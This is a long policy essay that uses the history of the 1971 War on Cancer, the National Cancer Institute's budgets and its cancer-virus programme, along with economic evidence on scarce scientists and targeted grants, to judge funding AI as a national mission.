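# What the War on Cancer teaches about funding AI as a national mission

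## What a mission programme is and how to judge one

A mission programme is a publicly funded research effort organised around one stated national goal. The best-known examples are the United States' Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Project Apollo, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. In 1971 the country set out to conquer cancer by similar means, in what became known as the War on Cancer. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran the programme. Governments now talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same terms. The US Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since November 2025, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, and politicians often describe AI funding as a race against a rival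 country.

Describing research funding as a national mission can raise the budget and change who decides what scientists work on. It can also make some work, such as research on how a technology might cause harm, look like a distraction. Governments have run programmes of this kind for about eighty years, and economists have measured part of what the money bought, so there is some evidence on whether the description makes the funding work better.

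### Goals and rivals

Mission framing means presenting research spending as a concentrated effort to reach a goal, usually by analogy with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Race framing means justifying the spending by the need to get there before a rival country. Speeches often combine the two, but either can occur alone. The War on Cancer had a goal but no rival, since a cure found in the Soviet Union would also have saved American patients. Apollo had both. The American defence build-up of the early 1980s had a rival but no single goal whose achievement would have ended it. Officials can measure progress against a goal. A rival imposes a deadline they do not control, so any pause to check for danger means losing ground.

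Missions also differ in how easy it is to tell when they are over. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, separates specific goals, such as landing a man on the Moon, from very broad ones, such as cutting carbon emissions. It also separates problems from opportunities, and its example of an opportunity is making the most of AI, which has no clear end point.

Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, think that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the wrong models for most of what governments now want. Each aimed at one technical capability and ended once it had achieved it. The government paid for all the research and was also the customer, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt the result. Work on climate change and disease meets none of these conditions. Many private parties must choose to use the new technology, which has to compete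 with existing products, and companies must pay for much of the development. The three economists still favour missions, but with long and stable funding for many competing approaches.

### Grants and contracts

A government that has chosen a goal must still decide how to fund the research. With an investigator-initiated grant, a scientist proposes a project and other scientists review it. With a research contract, the agency specifies the work and pays someone to do it. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Kyle Myers (2019) gives the usual case for grants, which is that scientists know best which ideas look promising. He adds that science rewards priority and prestige, so what scientists prefer to study may differ from what the public needs. The NIH therefore also runs targeted competitions, in which it names a topic and invites proposals.

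People have argued over this balance at the NIH for decades. According to Foray and colleagues, members of Congress and lobbies for particular diseases want money for work aimed directly at treatments, while leading biomedical researchers reply that nobody can find a cure without first understanding the disease. Drug companies have tended to side with the researchers, because they use the basic findings and don't want the NIH to develop treatments that compete with their own.

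An agency needs considerable expertise to use contracts well. A study of public procurement summarised by Foray and his co-authors concludes that buying works better when the agency specifies the performance it wants and leaves the design open. Even then, officials must understand the technology's limits and the setting in which people will use it. An agency that does not yet know what causes the problem can hardly write the specification.

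### The economic case for missions, and against

Economists agree that one reason to fund research publicly is that firms cannot capture the full value of a basic discovery, and so invest too little in finding one. This justifies a research budget, but does not by itself justify organising it around a goal. Advocates of missions also cite coordination, scale and political support. The most prominent advocate, the economist Mariana Mazzucato, holds that governments should invest from end to end, as in Apollo, and shape markets while they do it, according to *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, a review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology. The Royal Society of Arts makes a more modest claim in *Mission-Oriented Innovation Policy*, that a mission turns a vague challenge into concrete problems people can start working on.

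Political support may be the strongest of these arguments. Foray and colleagues blame the weak record of US energy research partly on changing goals and budgets, which also discouraged private investors. Defence research has had steadier funding because its large purchasing programmes create constituencies that defend the spending. But constituencies can also influence what gets researched. Powerful user groups have at times captured American farm research, and established firms with that kind of influence tend to push research towards small improvements in what they already sell.

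Missions raise three worries. The first is crowding out, where the mission draws money or researchers away from other useful work. The second is that a programme with a deadline has to choose an approach early, perhaps before anyone knows which will work, and contracts and careers then depend on that choice. Foray and his co-authors recommend diversity and competition for this reason. The third is that a mission may win its budget by promising far more than current knowledge supports, and people then start to treat the budget itself as success. *Does Science Policy Matter?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that the interested public sees a rise in cancer research funding as progress against cancer.

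*Seven Reasons Why Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies Seldom Work in Practice* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) cites the American mission to eradicate homelessness. The mission had bipartisan support, a large increase in money and methods that officials believed were backed by good evidence. It hardly changed the number of homeless people, and officials kept postponing the targets. This is a real failure, but a collection of failures picked out by critics doesn't show how often missions fail. It is more useful to ask which problems suit a mission.

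### Why some problems yield and others do not

Richard Nelson, one of the economists behind the 2012 study, asked in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* why a country that put a man on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. Part of his answer was that economists, policy analysts and engineers each saw the problem in their own field's terms and disputed everyone else's version, so arguments about facts became mixed up with arguments about values. He recommended trying things in sequence and learning from each trial.

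Nelson later worked out a more technical explanation in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002). He starts by observing that progress has been spectacular in computing and in parts of medicine, but slight in teaching children or managing firms. Money explains some of this difference. For example, drug companies neglect tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But doctors learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer and did much less well against breast and prostate cancer, even though a successful treatment for either would have been very profitable.

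Nelson's main explanation is that fast-moving fields rest on a strong applied science. With it, researchers can see which paths look promising and test an idea cheaply, in a wind tunnel or an animal, before anyone tries it at full scale. Nelson thinks this science grows out of the practice itself, provided that people can vary the practice in a controlled way, get a clear result and repeat it elsewhere. Sailors could take lime juice against scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins, because the instruction was easy to follow exactly and the result was plain to see. A good lesson is much harder to specify. It depends on the teacher, the other pupils and the home, and its effects may take years to appear, so a method that succeeds in one school often fails in the next.

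Nelson concludes from this that pouring money into practice where understanding is weak is "a poor bet", and that the first step is to fund the science. He concedes that scientists make this argument in a self-serving way, and warns that building the missing science can take a very long time. He counts medical research on environmental causes of cancer among the weak areas, because animal tests reveal little there. Research on preventing harm may therefore be hard for the same reasons that schooling is hard, whether or not anyone funds it.

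Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, turned the argument into three rules, which they published in *Nature* in 2008. According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they expect research to solve a social problem quickly when:

1. the technology itself contains most of the link between cause and effect, as a vaccine does;
2. people can judge the result by criteria that few dispute;
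3. the research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

If a problem fails these tests, they say, officials should present the programme as a long-term search for basic knowledge with a significant chance of failure. Few politicians would describe a new mission that way. Some AI problems pass the tests and others fail. Engineers can score a new model on a benchmark within hours and try again, which is close to Nelson's ideal. It is much harder to measure progress towards doubling the productivity of science or preventing a harm that has not happened yet.

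### What extra money buys when researchers are scarce

Even a well-chosen mission buys less research than its budget suggests if it needs people who take ten years to train. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, the economist Paul Romer (2001) starts with a case where people are the only input, so research spending equals the number of researchers times their average wage. If that number is fixed, extra spending can only raise the wage. Each firm that wins a subsidy hires more scientists, but it hires them away from other firms, and the country does no more research than before.

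Supply is seldom quite that rigid. Economists measure how far it responds with an elasticity, *e*: the percentage by which research effort rises when wages rise by 1%. Write *S* for spending, *w* for the wage and *L* for effort. Then *S* = *wL*, and *L* is proportional to *w*^*e*. The second relation, turned round, makes *w* proportional to *L*^(1/*e*). Put that into the first and *S* is proportional to *L*^(1 + 1/*e*), which gives

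*L* ∝ *S*^(*e*/(1 + *e*)).

The exponent is always below one, so effort grows more slowly than money. If a whole field's spending doubles, the result is as follows.

| Elasticity *e* | Rise in research effort | Rise in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |

To double the effort in a field, a government would have to multiply the field's spending by eight at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 2.8 at an elasticity of 2.

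Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American wage data and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. Standard estimates of what such spending achieves may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. According to figures Romer takes from Goolsbee, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of national income between 1980 and 1984, and as a result physicists' wages rose by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which covers his results for 1968 to 1994, reports that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This pattern supports his reading, because a general boom in engineering would have raised pay in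 all these fields.

Employers who get no federal money also have to pay the higher wage. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that has to match what defence contractors pay electrical engineers and can then afford less research of its own. This crowding out happens through the labour market, so counting cancelled grants would miss it.

Romer considers two main replies. The first is that research also uses equipment, and suppliers can make more of it. But equipment took only 5 to 7% of research spending in American universities. This reply is stronger for a programme that spends heavily on computers, as an AI programme may, at least until chips also run short. The second reply is that higher pay draws more people into science in the long run. Romer finds this response weak among Americans and much stronger among foreigners. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering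 doctorates awarded each year by US universities rose from about 12,500 to 19,000, and non-citizens accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. A country that keeps foreign researchers out because it sees itself in a race therefore loses the group of potential researchers that responded most to higher pay.

There is also evidence that public research spending increases private research spending. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied the rise in defence research across rich countries after 2001. The think tank ITIF (2019) reports that they found 10% more public spending on defence research led to 4.3% more private research spending. Both findings can be true. Firms in a favoured industry may spend more of their own money on research while firms elsewhere pay more for the same engineers, and a study of one group can miss the effect on the other.

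Scientists also resist changing their subject. Myers examined NIH competitions that each set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the one the NIH had named, but both effects faded after four to five years. He also used scientists' decisions about whether to enter to estimate how much money it would take to change their direction. Scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million to shift their work by 30%, a change he often saw in the data. That is more than any common NIH grant provides.

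Closeness to the topic drew scientists to apply more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that having past work in the top 1% for closeness to the topic had about 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. New money for a named goal will therefore go mostly to people who already work near it, and an agency can fill a programme with projects without getting many scientists to change direction.

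This evidence does not show that targeting is a mistake. The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) finds that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. The competitions Myers studied were also much smaller than a national mission. A programme that lasts twenty years can train new scientists in its subject instead of paying established ones to switch.

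### Four questions for any mission programme

The first test of a mission programme is whether it reached the goal its founders stated at the start, since officials tend to revise targets they are about to miss. A programme may also produce useful results other than the one it was set up to get, and these should be reported separately as by-products.

A programme's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Progress after a launch proves little if the science was already advancing. The counterfactual is especially hard to estimate where private firms are spending heavily on the same thing, as they are in AI.

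Judging a mission programme includes asking what it displaced. Grants in other fields that fell as the mission's budget rose are easy to see. Researchers who changed employer or subject are harder to trace, and so is the work that unsubsidised firms gave up when wages rose.

Finally, what became of work on preventing harm? Safety research studies how a technology could cause harm and how to prevent it; the nearest equivalent in medicine is research on preventing illness. A mission can leave such work out of its goal, or protect it with a set-aside, a fixed share of the budget reserved for one purpose. It can also fund the work and ignore the findings, so the size of the safety budget answers only part of the question.

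## The National Cancer Act of 1971: the promise, the money and what other research lost

Congress founded the NCI in 1937. By 1970 the institute was spending about $180 million a year, and within six years its budget had quadrupled. The pressure for the increase came mainly from a small group of private citizens around Mary Lasker, an advertising executive's widow who had campaigned for medical research since the 1940s. KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021) traces her interest to a childhood visit to the family's laundress, who lay in bed with breast cancer, surrounded by her seven children. In 1959 Lasker complained on television that Americans spent more on chewing gum than on cancer research.

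By the end of the 1960s Lasker had better arguments. Doctors at the NCI had greatly improved the chances of children with one kind of leukaemia by giving them chemotherapy, which many of their colleagues considered poison. After Apollo reached the Moon, she began to call for a similar effort on cancer. In December 1969 a committee she had founded bought a full-page newspaper advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer".

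Rettig (1977), in *Cancer Crusade*, his history of the Act, finds no single event that started the campaign. Lasker had lost her access to the White House when her friend Lyndon Johnson left office, and she suspected that the NIH and most scientists cared more about medical research in general than about curing particular diseases. Rettig speculates that her rich allies had their own motive, since cancer was the one major illness for which private wealth could not buy a solution.

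Lasker reached Congress through Ralph Yarborough, a Texas senator who chaired the committee responsible for health. In April 1970, at his request, the Senate set up a panel of outside consultants on "the conquest of cancer". Its chairman was Benno Schmidt, an investment banker who sat on the board of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The 26 members included at least eight millionaires, as well as union representatives, eminent cancer doctors, and supporters of President Nixon and of his Democratic rival, Senator Edward Kennedy. Schmidt wanted a short, unanimous report with a few recommendations that Congress could easily turn into law, and he got one by the end of the year. The panel asked for a new government agency for cancer, a national plan, and a budget of $800 million to $1 billion by 1976.

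### A cure by 1976

Yarborough had told the Senate that the panel would recommend how to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976, the bicentennial of American independence. A House resolution also named 1976. One panel member, Wendell Scott, promised "vast inroads" in a relatively short time. In his State of the Union address in January 1971, Nixon asked for an extra $100 million and for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and reached the Moon. Robin Scheffler, a historian of science quoted by KFF Health News, thinks Nixon mainly wanted to take the issue away from his likely opponents in the 1972 election.

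Schmidt later said that he had never expected quick cures. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* (2021) quotes him recalling in 1995 that nobody knew what cancer was, so "fundamental basic research" had to come first. Schmidt had led the campaign and was recalling it 24 years later, and the hospital that published the quote was one on whose board he sat. Documents from the time support part of his account. The Senate panel's report acknowledged that scientists didn't fully understand cancer. In its report for 1974, the President's Cancer Panel (1974), a three-member body that Schmidt also chaired, warned Congress and the public not to expect a quick breakthrough. It added that no one in authority confused the programme with the Manhattan Project or the space programme, but the President, to whom Schmidt addressed the report, had made that comparison himself.

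But this caution came only after the funding. While Congress was debating the bill, Scott and others were promising rapid progress, and Rettig judges that the Moon comparison helped the campaigners a great deal, even though it fitted cancer badly. Craig Thompson, who was running Memorial Sloan Kettering at the Act's fiftieth anniversary, attributes the poor fit to NASA already having the physics it needed when it planned Apollo. By the rules Nelson and Sarewitz later set out, cancer in 1971 called for a long search with a real chance of failure. One guest at the signing ceremony remembered that most of the scientists did not share the politicians' broad smiles.

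The goal soon became vaguer. When NCI staff planned the new programme, they defined its aim as reducing the number of people who get cancer, suffer from it and die of it, with no deadline. Some 250 scientists on forty panels worked on the plan and produced seven volumes. Rettig reports that the plan helped officials explain the programme to Congress but hardly affected how they ran it from day to day.

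### The fight over a separate agency

By then Yarborough had lost his seat, so in January 1971 Kennedy and a Republican, Jacob Javits, introduced the panel's bill. It would have moved cancer research out of the NIH and into an independent agency, much as Congress had created NASA for space. The campaigners argued that six or seven layers of officials stood between the NCI's director and anyone with real power. They also thought the NIH would never put cures first.

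Most medical scientists opposed the bill. They argued that cancer research depends on discoveries in the rest of biology, so separating the two would damage both. They also feared that it would start the break-up of the NIH. The administration never settled on a policy of its own. In January it wanted to spend more without a new law, and by spring it was offering to reorganise the NCI inside the NIH. In April the nationally syndicated advice columnist Ann Landers took up the cause, and the campaigners lobbied the White House directly. Nixon announced his own bill in May, and by June his officials had altered it to suit Schmidt's panel. The Senate passed it in July by 79 to 1.

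The scientists did better in the House. Paul Rogers, who chaired the health subcommittee, held four weeks of hearings and wrote a bill that kept the NCI within the NIH. The House passed it by 350 votes to 5, and negotiators from the two chambers worked out a compromise. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971.

The NCI stayed inside the NIH, but on unusual terms:

- The President now appointed its director.
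- The director sent the institute's budget request straight to the President's budget office. The NIH and its parent department could comment on the request but could not change it.
- A three-member President's Cancer Panel, with Schmidt in the chair, watched over the programme and reported to the President.
- A new advisory board of presidential appointees could investigate anything the institute did.

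Rogers had put the budget bypass in his bill against the advice of the medical schools' association.

The scientists had kept the NIH in one piece but had barely contested the money, and Rettig explains why. Some expected that if cancer research did well, everyone would. Arguing that money could not buy a cure invited the question of whether it bought any progress at all, and saying that cancer was getting more than its share made scientists sound as if they were protecting their own grants. They argued mostly from examples, and nobody carefully tested the panel's central claim that recent discoveries had opened exceptional opportunities. Rettig points out that cancer science was in better shape in 1971 than ever before, but that people could have said the same in 1966 or 1976. The question was whether it had improved enough to justify a much larger programme.

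### How fast the money grew

The Act authorised about $1.6 billion over three years. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress votes the actual money, the appropriation, each year. The table shows what the NCI spent, as reported by Schmidt, beside its appropriations, as listed by the NIH. The last column adjusts for inflation using the US consumer price index, which rose 47% between 1970 and 1976. The adjustment is approximate, because government budget years then ran from July to June and laboratory costs may have risen at a different rate.

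| Budget year | NCI spending ($ million) | NCI appropriation ($ million) | Spending in 1970 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 180 | 181 | 180 |
| 1971 | 232 | 233 | 222 |
| 1972 | 378 | 379 | 351 |
| 1973 | 432 | 492 | 378 |
| 1974 | 589 | 527 | 464 |
| 1975 | 691 | 692 | 498 |
| 1976 | 762 | 762 | 520 |

Spending more than tripled in the four years to 1974, and after inflation it rose about two and a half times. The Nixon administration caused the pause in 1973 by impounding funds, which means refusing to spend money that Congress had approved. It released them in 1974. That probably explains why the NCI spent about $60 million less than its appropriation in one year and about $60 million more in the next. By 1976 the budget was close to the lower end of what the Senate panel had asked for.

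In 1974 the institute spent $217.7 million of its $589 million on research grants and $95 million on research contracts. Most of the rest went to contracts for supplies and services, the institute's own laboratories, construction, training, and a "cancer control" programme to spread existing methods of diagnosis and treatment. According to the National Cancer Institute (1974), grants made up 50% of its combined spending on research grants, research contracts and related support in 1972 and 55% in 1974. Contracts grew, but grants grew faster, although the critics had feared that a mission would replace grants with contracts.

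### The dispute of 1974

In 1974 NBC broadcast a television programme called "The War Within the War on Cancer". Arthur Kornberg of Stanford, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on DNA, said that the government had diverted money from basic research to cancer. He said that some basic research programmes had shrunk or closed as a result, as had programmes to train young scientists. Salvador Luria, a Nobel laureate at MIT, thought the whole effort misunderstood the nature of research. Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University, whose term on the NCI's advisory board had just ended, said that cancer research could not flourish "in the midst of a biological desert".

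Schmidt replied about a week later in a speech to the American Society of Biological Chemists. *National TV Attack on Cancer Program Gets Response from Schmidt*, a June 1974 report in the trade newsletter The Cancer Letter, gives his figures. The NCI's research grants had risen from $72 million in 1970 to $217.7 million in 1974, more than the institute's entire budget in any year before 1971. They paid for 2,019 projects at 367 institutions. But he said he was "deeply concerned" about cuts at four other NIH institutes: those for general medical sciences, allergy and infectious diseases, arthritis and metabolic diseases, and neurological diseases. He said he couldn't be sure that the cancer programme had caused the cuts, but that it was difficult to prove that it hadn't when they had in fact happened.

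The argument continued at the next meeting of the NCI's advisory board. Harold Amos, a member from Harvard, sided with Kornberg. He said that since 1971 someone with "a pure idea" had been less likely to get a good review and funding. Philippe Shubik, another member, agreed that something was wrong but thought the numbers were irrelevant, because the programme had changed the atmosphere. Schmidt answered that an agency supports scientists' own ideas with dollars, and that the critics would soon notice if he took the dollars away.

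His total is correct, but the President's Cancer Panel reported for 1974 that only $94.7 million of it, or 44%, went to traditional investigator-initiated grants. Another $91 million went to centres, and most of the remainder went to clinical trial groups and to task forces on particular organs. Centre grants can pay for excellent basic science, and recipients included Harvard, Stanford and the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory. But the grants go to institutions, so they are little help to a young biologist elsewhere with an idea of her own. Schmidt also said that the NCI was funding slightly over half of the traditional applications that reviewers approved, but he gave no figure for the years before the Act, so this doesn't answer Amos.

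The critics' claim can be checked against the NIH budget tables. These are the appropriations for the four institutes Schmidt named, with the NCI for comparison.

| Institute | 1970 ($ million) | 1973 | 1974 | 1976 | Change 1970–76 after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medical sciences | 148 | 183 | 168 | 187 | −14% |
| Allergy and infectious diseases | 97 | 113 | 111 | 127 | −11% |
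| Arthritis and metabolic diseases | 132 | 167 | 154 | 180 | −7% |
| Neurological diseases | 97 | 131 | 121 | 144 | +1% |
| All four | 475 | 595 | 554 | 638 | −8% |
| NCI | 181 | 492 | 527 | 762 | +186% |

All four did have their budgets cut in 1974, by a combined 7%, while prices rose by 11%. Their actual spending probably fell by less, because impounded money was released. Over the whole period they lost about a twelfth of their buying power. The worst loss was at general medical sciences, the institute most closely associated with basic biology. Rettig says its budget grew by 14% between 1971 and 1976, though the figures in his table come to 17%. Prices rose by 40% over the same period.

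This loss is real, but far too small to call a desert. It is also not clear that cancer funding caused it. If the NCI had simply taken money from the four institutes, they should have suffered most when it grew fastest. Its appropriation rose by 62% in 1972 and by 30% in 1973, and in both years the four institutes' budgets also rose faster than prices. Their cut came in 1974, when the NCI's appropriation rose by only 7%.

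The other institutes had not been doing well before the Act either. Between 1967 and 1970 the combined budget of three of them grew by less than 2% while prices rose by 16%. This excludes neurology, because eye research moved to a new institute in 1970. The NCI did hardly better in those years. Without the Act, all of them, including the NCI, would probably have had a lean decade, and it is hard to believe that Congress would have given the extra cancer money to general biology.

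There is still a good case that the Act hurt the other institutes once money was tight. Between 1971 and 1976 the NCI took about half of the increase in the NIH's research budgets, and its share of those budgets rose from 20% to 35%. Rettig blames both Congress, which supported cancer research strongly and the rest weakly, and the budget bypass. Because the NCI's request went straight to the President's budget office, nobody at the NIH or in its parent department could weigh cancer research against everything else. A senator tried to abolish the bypass in 1976 and failed. Schmidt himself lobbied for the other institutes, without much effect.

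Basic biomedical research at the NIH as a whole probably grew, though much more of it now came through a cancer institute. In its report for 1976, the President's Cancer Panel (1976) put the NCI's basic research at $396 million, against less than $100 million in 1970. After inflation, that is a gain of at least $170 million in 1970 dollars, while the four other institutes lost about $40 million. The panel's broad definition included construction, fellowships and $79 million of research contracts, some of them for the search for cancer viruses. Counting only traditional basic research grants gives $152 million, or about $104 million in 1970 dollars. All the NCI's research grants in 1970, basic or not, came to $72 million, so even this strict count shows a gain of more than $30 million, which nearly makes up the loss elsewhere.

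That gave biologists a reason to present their work as cancer research. The NCI insisted that it would fund work with no obvious link to the disease, and Schmidt argued in 1976 that nobody could tell in advance which discoveries would prove relevant. The budget tables don't show how many applicants changed their descriptions to fit, or how many changed their research. The NCI's growth may have done little to help scientists who studied nerves or bacteria.

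Kornberg had a stronger case about training. The administration had cut the NIH's training grants and fellowships, arguing that the country already had enough biomedical scientists. The President's Cancer Panel disagreed and asked Nixon to restore them. It noted that the NCI mostly paid for training after the doctorate, while the other institutes had paid for most of the doctoral students, who might move into cancer research later. The government was quickly raising demand for researchers while training fewer. Romer's argument about scarce scientists suggests that extra research money would then tend to raise salaries.

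### Side effects at the NIH

The NIH also lost senior leaders. Once the President appointed the NCI's director, he had to appoint the NIH director too, or the subordinate would have outranked the chief. After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon asked nearly 2,000 senior officials to resign, and the NIH director, Robert Marston, lost his job. His successor lasted less than two years. Two deputy directors with more than twenty years at the agency also left, and both blamed the administration's attitude to research. Rettig thinks the cancer law was only one of several causes of this turmoil.

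Other disease lobbies noticed what the cancer campaigners had achieved. Congress modelled a 1972 heart disease law on the 1971 Act, and the heart institute was the only one besides the cancer institute to keep its share of the NIH's research budget through 1976. More such laws followed, pushing the NIH towards running demonstration projects and educating doctors, which many of its senior staff thought it was unsuited to do.

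### Cancer centres, trials and data

The Act's most visible product was a national network of cancer centres. When it passed, the NCI recognised three comprehensive cancer centres, which combined laboratory research with advanced treatment: Memorial Sloan Kettering, the M. D. Anderson hospital in Houston and Roswell Park in Buffalo. The Act authorised fifteen more. Congress removed that limit in 1974, and by 1976 there were nineteen. The NCI mostly gave the title to hospitals and universities that already did strong cancer research. It promised them no preference for future grants, and most of their money came from sources other than the NCI.

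Congress had wanted the centres to be scientifically excellent and spread across the country, so that most people would live within 120 miles of one. But excellent institutions were not evenly spread. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, found in 1976 that the first seventeen centres had missed the geographical aim and had not become the places where local doctors went to learn the latest methods. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had served on the NCI's advisory board, complained that the centres paid for inferior research. Schmidt answered in the 1976 report by listing them, among them Yale, Johns Hopkins and Duke. The list shows that the money went to reputable institutions, but not that it produced better work there than ordinary grants would have.

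The Act gets some credit for clinical trial networks that predate it. The NCI began coordinating a national programme of cooperative drug trials in 1955, and doctors treating childhood leukaemia were already working with experimental drugs in the 1960s. The trial groups had far more money after 1971. Spending on treatment research rose from $147 million in 1973 to an estimated $195 million in 1974.

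Rogers had also rescued the cancer control programme, which was about to expire. Its budget grew from $5.5 million in 1973 to about $54 million in 1976. One of its projects, run jointly with the American Cancer Society, was a set of 28 centres for detecting breast cancer. The Senate panel had claimed that if every hospital used the best existing methods, half of cancer patients would survive for five years instead of a third. According to Rettig, the main difficulty was that specialists disagreed about which methods were best.

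The Act also told the National Cancer Institute to collect, analyse and publish data on the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of cancer, and to set up an international data bank for cancer research. Until then, the institute had relied on occasional surveys of selected areas, in 1937, 1947–48 and 1969–71, because most states did not require doctors to report cancer cases.

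## The search for cancer viruses, 1964–1978

The NCI had already been running its own mission for seven years when Congress passed the National Cancer Act. The Special Virus Cancer Program, which started in 1964 as the Special Virus Leukemia Program, aimed to find the viruses that cause human cancer and make vaccines against them. Its planners settled on a likely answer before anyone had proved it, and the Act then gave them more money to pursue it.

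### Why viruses looked like the answer

Around 1910 Peyton Rous, a pathologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, ground up a tumour from a hen and strained it through filters too fine for bacteria. Healthy chickens he injected with the liquid developed the same cancer. Few cancer researchers followed this up, partly because doctors never saw patients catch the disease from one another. A committee that advised the new NCI on research in 1938 left viruses out of its report.

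Carl Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, dates the change to 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross had given mice leukaemia with a cell-free extract containing a virus. Within a few years researchers had found several more mouse leukaemia viruses and a mouse virus that caused 23 kinds of tumour in hamsters. Baker helped plan the programme and directed the NCI from 1969 to 1972, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

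There was less evidence from people. Denis Burkitt, a surgeon working in Africa, mapped cases of a fast-growing lymphoma in children and found that their distribution resembled that of some infectious diseases. Researchers in London examined the tumours under an electron microscope and saw what they took to be particles of a virus, now called the Epstein–Barr virus. Nicholas Wade reported in *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971), an investigation for the journal *Science*, that the NCI launched its programme largely because of this finding.

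The polio vaccine also encouraged the search for cancer viruses. A charity had funded a concentrated push against polio that produced a vaccine sooner than most experts had predicted. That success left many polio virologists without a subject, and some moved to cancer. Robin Scheffler, who wrote a history of the search, told the Cancer History Project that NCI scientists talked about polio all the time.

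But nobody had shown that a virus caused any human cancer. The standard proof requires infecting a healthy subject, which no one could do with people. Scheffler searched medical journals, annual reports and congressional testimony for a discovery or scientific consensus that justified the programme and found neither. He compares the programme to a Moonshot whose engineers built the rocket while others disputed whether the planet existed. The animal results were a good reason to look for human cancer viruses but a much weaker reason to plan a vaccine, which could make a large difference only if a few viruses caused a large share of cancers.

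### Planning backwards from a vaccine

The NCI asked Congress for a special $10 million and got it. In an oral history that The Cancer Letter reprinted, Baker recalled that the institute's director then told him and a colleague, Louis Carrese, to write a plan for spending the money. They wrote it with the virologist Frank Rauscher in three weeks.

The planners called their method the Convergence Technique and borrowed it from defence and space programmes. They worked out every step needed before a vaccine could be used, from finding the virus to mass production, and wanted to prepare for all of them at once. Their charts showed the route as boxes joined by arrows, with labels such as "decision point". Scheffler says that Baker justified the haste by telling meetings how many people had died of cancer in the previous few minutes. A vaccine passes Nelson and Sarewitz's tests once somebody has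 found the virus, but in 1964 the planners had not found it.

The virus program's planners chose contracts over grants to keep control of the work. They followed the model of the NCI's search for cancer drugs, which had spent about $330 million since 1955 but, in Wade's judgement, had missed many of the most useful ones.

Some of the work clearly suited contracts. Bacteria and stray viruses had contaminated many of the researchers' cell cultures, and some cultures were mislabelled. The NCI paid for standard cell lines, purified viruses, antibodies and banks of human tissue, which nobody else was producing in sufficient quantity. Contractors also ran large surveys. *Steve Oroszlan*, a colleague's memoir of a virologist at one contract laboratory, describes a survey of cancer patients for signs of adenoviruses, which infect people and cause tumours in newborn hamsters. The result was negative,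 and the laboratory moved on to retroviruses, which carry their genes as RNA instead of DNA. Gary Kelloff, who worked in the programme, recalled in an NIH oral history that ruling out adenoviruses left researchers without a candidate, so they turned to retroviruses more or less automatically.

### Who controlled the money

The programme's budget grew from $10 million in 1964 to $36 million in 1971 and $49 million in 1972. In 1971 the programme took nearly two-thirds of the money in the NCI division that studied the causes of cancer, leaving just over a third for all other suspected causes.

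Three branch chiefs, Robert Huebner, Robert Manaker and George Todaro, controlled between $6 million and $9 million each. The NIH panel that judged virology grant applications allocated about $6 million for the whole country. Wade found that six of the nine members of the panel reviewing Huebner's contracts held contracts from the programme, and two others worked for the NCI. A member could vote for a contract without comment but had to justify a vote against it in writing, and the chairman counted abstentions as votes in favour. Members often received the papers on the morning of the meeting.

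Almost all the critics who spoke to Wade did so anonymously, many because they feared losing funds. He also heard that the average contract had become much better in the previous two years. But his account of the panels, which is more damaging, rests on names and dollar figures.

Officials also needed results to show Congress. In July 1971 a contractor in Houston announced a probable human cancer virus, but laboratories on Huebner's side of the programme soon concluded it was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cells. That December a team in Los Angeles announced another, and a team at Georgetown University immediately announced a third. Neither team had published its findings in a journal. In February 1975 The Cancer Letter ran the headline "NCI Is Convinced It Has Isolated Human Cancer Virus". None of these turned out to be the human cancer virus the programme was looking for.

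### The Zinder committee

In 1973 the advisory board created by the Act asked nine scientists, led by the geneticist Norton Zinder, to examine the programme. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* gives their findings, published in March 1974. The table shows funding for fiscal 1972, with averages calculated from the totals. The figure for cancer-related grants comes from the NCI's reply.

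| Fiscal 1972 | Awards | Total ($ million) | Average per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus programme contracts | 131 | 42 | $321,000 |
| Other NCI virology grants | about 100 | 7 | $70,000 |
| All NIH virology grants | about 2,000 | 120 | $60,000 |
| Cancer-related part of the NIH grants | 1,090 | 58 | $53,000 |

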